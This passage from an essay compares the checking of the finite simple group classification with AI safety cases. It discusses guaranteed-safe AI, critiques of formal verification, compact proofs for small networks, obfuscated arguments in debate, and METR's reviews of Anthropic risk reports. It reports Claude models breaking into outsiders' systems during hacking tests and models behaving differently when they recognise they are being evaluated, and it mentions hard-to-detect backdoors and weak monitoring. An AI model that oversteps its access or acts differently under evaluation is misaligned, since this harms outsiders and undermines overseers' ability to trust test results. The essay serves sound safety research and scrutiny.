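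A proof's model of the world can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or other outsiders during tests of the models' hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Somebody could have correctly proved beforehand that nothing in the simulation as described could reach an outside computer, and the break-ins would still have happened.

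### Why a proof is weaker evidence for M

As with the definitions in the classification's headline statement, a person has to judge whether M fits what it is meant to describe.

The proof of the classification was good evidence that its definitions were right, because a wrong definition of a sporadic group would have made the theorem impossible to prove. Mistakes in M, however, tend to make safety easier to prove. The most likely mistake is to leave something out, and the prover doesn't have to rule out any route to harm that M omits. A surprisingly easy proof may even be a sign that M is too simple.

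Group theorists can also test a definition with more mathematics, for example by proving that it gives a simple group of the right size. Nobody can prove that M matches a data centre, so engineers have to inspect it and take measurements, and their results go out of date when somebody changes a network setting.

Writing M down formally still helps, because critics can see and challenge every assumption. Ord and colleagues also recommend a second, independent argument. If two teams build separate models, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both models are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But two teams that rely on the same description of the network could easily share a mistake, just as both versions of the classification could share a wrong Schur multiplier.

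### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for using proofs in AI safety is a position paper by seventeen researchers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with three things:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
2. a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
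3. a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose the specification is that the system never takes an action likely to harm a person. Somebody first has to define harm and causation formally. The world model then has to predict whether a given action would lead to harm in a given situation, and the verifier has to show that the system avoids all such actions. The certificate can be an absolute proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable as the verifier gets more computing time.

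Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this much assurance. Testers can miss a serious failure, and someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. Users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, although its developers had evaluated it for months. A test result also holds only if later conditions resemble the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably low, but only while other drivers behave as they did.

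They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it's less clear that it applies to AI. Engineers could measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, and they didn't have to guard against the bridge itself exploiting gaps in their calculations, as an AI system might.

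The proposal does allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. A developer may use a range of models, and the chosen model should cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, overestimate what could go wrong. Accounting for doubt about M in this way would weaken the one-in-a-million guarantee above to about one in a thousand, but make it more accurate. This approach can't account for possibilities that nobody has thought of. A developer who says that a model covers every relevant effect is claiming that a list of cases is complete, and the classification's experts got such a claim wrong more than once.

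Since 2024, AI has made the proofs much easier to write, as the formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification showed. Those projects did little for the other two components of the proposal, because their definitions came from established mathematics and they didn't have to describe anything outside it.

### What critics and defenders dispute

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concerns the world model. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

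*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology. The speaker says a proof about what happens in a human body would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody yet knows what much of our RNA does. The speaker likes the more modest idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, because a developer who built only verified tools would lose to competitors who built more capable systems.

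A third objection comes from the theory of computation. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a serious obstacle for a system that has to check itself from scratch, but less of one if the developer supplies a certificate, because solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check.

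Defenders answer that developers can choose what they build. In a reply under Dickson's post, a commenter who is apparently Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen researchers, writes that people should design systems so that others can formally verify their safety. The halting problem illustrates the idea. No program can decide for every other program whether it eventually stops, but a programmer can easily write a program that provably stops. Within a decade, the commenter also expects much more powerful adversaries, which would make verification more necessary, and AI that is much better at mathematics, which would make it easier. He concedes that the transition would be very hard and that people might die.

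Since that exchange, the prediction that proofs would take less work to write has held up well. If formal verification was unpopular mainly because proofs took experts years to write, much of the reason for its unpopularity is gone. Dickson's objection about the natural sciences is as strong as before, because writing proofs faster doesn't help us understand how a cell works.

The two sides are often talking about different kinds of harm. Designing for verification makes sense for a sandbox, an access-control program or a computer chip, since people build these and can build them to match a model. It doesn't help much when the harm depends on how an immune system reacts or whether a voter is persuaded, because nobody designed immune systems or voters. Even for a sandbox, the proof has to cover the configuration people use, since a verified program with the wrong setting would also have let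 Claude onto the internet.

### Short proofs about small networks

A bound on a trained network avoids part of the modelling problem because the weights are known exactly. If the network is small enough, the proof can consist of running the network on every input.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. These are simple versions of the networks behind language models. If K is 4 and each number is a whole number from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For a language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits.

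A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation of this kind into a guarantee:

1. They write a verifier program based on the explanation.
2. The program takes the network's weights and calculates a lower limit on its accuracy over a specified range of inputs.
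3. They compare how high the limit is and how much computing it takes. A faithful explanation gives a higher limit with less computing.

If the explanation is poor, the limit will be too low to be useful, but it will still be true. This is an advantage over a world model, since a mistake in M can make the guarantee false.

Gross and colleagues found that understanding their networks better let them write shorter proofs, but those networks had a single layer and lacked several parts that ordinary language models have. The researchers could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what information the network copies forward, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

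The biggest obstacle in "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" was compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a network never accounts for everything in its weights, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts do as much damage as they can. Suppose a network prefers the right answer by a margin of 5, and ten unexplained effects can each shift the margin by 1 in either direction. In the worst case they reduce it by 10, which is more than the whole margin, so the proof fails. If their directions are random, they typically shift it by only about √10 ≈ 3, and the network is usually right. Networks with more layers have more of these effects to add up.

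Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might consider typical cases instead of worst cases. The result would be an estimate, not a proof. That may be acceptable if users are honest, but it would be much less reassuring if someone is searching for the input that makes all ten effects act in the same direction.

Other researchers published follow-up papers on the method in 2024 and 2025. Applying it to safety would require a formal definition of a harmful answer, which is much harder to write than a definition of "the largest of four numbers".

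### Debate and flaws that neither side can find

Debate is a proposal for judging arguments that are too long for a person to check. Two AI systems, A and B, take opposite sides. A splits the question into smaller ones and gives an answer to each. B picks an answer to dispute, A splits that question again, and they continue until the question is small enough for a judge to settle. The judge reads only one path through the argument, so the judge will miss an error unless B picks a wrong answer to dispute.

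*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how A can defeat this with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither side can locate. For example, suppose x is the product of two 500-digit primes, and A claims that x is prime. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false.

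B can know that A is wrong, because the random test for prime numbers described earlier shows, without finding a factor, that x isn't prime. But to pick the false claim, B has to know roughly where the factor is, and no known method can factor such a number in a reasonable time. B can only guess, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right. A doesn't need to know which claim is false either.

This trick doesn't work on Lean, which requires a proof for each range, but it could work in a written safety case. A critic might be sure that a 186-page argument's conclusion is too strong but be unable to identify the incorrect sentence.

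In the 2025 answer, B estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of picking one to dispute. In the example, B can assign 99.9% to the claim about each range. Those estimates imply that, on average, one of the 1,000 claims is false, so the judge has no reason to accept that all of them are true. A could object only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, but A doesn't know where the factor is either.

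The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means B's estimates count as good enough if no efficient program could tell them from the truth. If A uses the same method one level down, B's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims. For 1,000 claims, the error is at most one in a million.

This guarantee applies only if the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A long chain of steps that must all be right is not stable, as the earlier estimate for FormaTheoria's proof showed. An argument with several separate lines of evidence is much more stable, so the method may suit a good safety case better than it suits a long mathematical proof.

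The debate result is a theorem about a formal model in which the debaters follow their best available strategies and the judge settles the smallest questions correctly. Anyone who uses it to argue that a real system is safe also has to show that real debaters and judges behave this way.

### What carries over from the classification

Four practices that would have exposed the classification's gaps earlier also make sense for safety-relevant derivations.

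- **Publish the list of cases and assumptions.** Each entry should name the argument or test that covers it. A reader can then look for missing cases without repeating the tests.
- **Don't rest a case on unpublished work.** If part of the evidence has to stay secret, the derivation should say which conclusions depend on it.
- **Have a second team derive the result independently.** The team should build its own model before seeing the first one, since a shared model can carry a shared mistake.
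- **Keep open errata.** The list should include mistakes that change no conclusion, because they show how carefully people are reading.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already follows part of this. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, divides the argument into eight numbered claims and lists limitations. Claim 7 is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the company hasn't overlooked a case. Judging by what happened with the quasithin groups, a reviewer with limited time should start with that claim.

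The classification theorem has an exact statement, which helped make its proof trustworthy. A typical safety case concludes that a risk is "low", so two careful readers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether that conclusion follows.

Reviewers of AI safety arguments also have much less time than group theorists, who took 24 years to replace Mason's typescript. Anthropic's August report covered models as of July 15, and by November 12 critics were discussing the system card of a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. A review that takes even a year will cover a model that few people still use.

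Group theorists had little to gain from hiding a gap and could expect credit for finding one. A company that sells a model has a strong financial interest in concluding that the model is safe. The company may still be honest, but readers of its safety argument can't rely on its motives as group theorists could rely on Aschbacher's.

An AI system, unlike a finite group, can also affect the evidence by behaving differently when somebody studies it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers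 can't tell how much to discount the good results.

Finally, undiscovered errors in the classification hurt nobody. Claude's four break-ins affected outsiders, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for outside evaluators, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also reports that the company overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. "Probably repairable" is therefore much less reassuring for a deployed system than it was for a theorem.

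### METR's review of a real safety case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, where Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the report's conclusion as their best guess, but not with much of its argument. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

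An AI system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is incomplete, just as the classification theorem was true in the 1990s although its proof was incomplete. But the theorem will stay true, while a system that is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage may become unsafe when its developers improve it.

Independence matters here too. The report uses four lines of argument to support its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", though each alone reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If, for illustration, each had a 30% chance of missing a real problem and they failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the same problem could defeat all four, such as the model recognizing tests, the figure could stay near 30%.

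Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So an outsider who read only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, however carefully they read it.

The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it on the internal report alone, without further access to Anthropic's data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

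In later reviews, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This compromise is useful because readers can see where the argument rests on testimony, though they still can't check that testimony. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

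METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can change. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside review has also led to corrections. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In a process fairly close to open errata, METR (2026) then published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

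According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, and mathematicians rarely face either. Anthropic's solution is to let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers now have access similar to employees'. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

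Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and work in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that it has too few people and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the new terms don't address the social ties or METR's lack of legal authority.

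The published reviews are some evidence against the harshest reading, because METR twice told readers that Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support their conclusions. But we can't tell from them what a less friendly reviewer would have found. The classification had critics such as Serre, who had no obligations to the group theorists and could ask anyone for the manuscript. A company's safety case needs at least one reviewer who is similarly independent and whose access the company can't withdraw.
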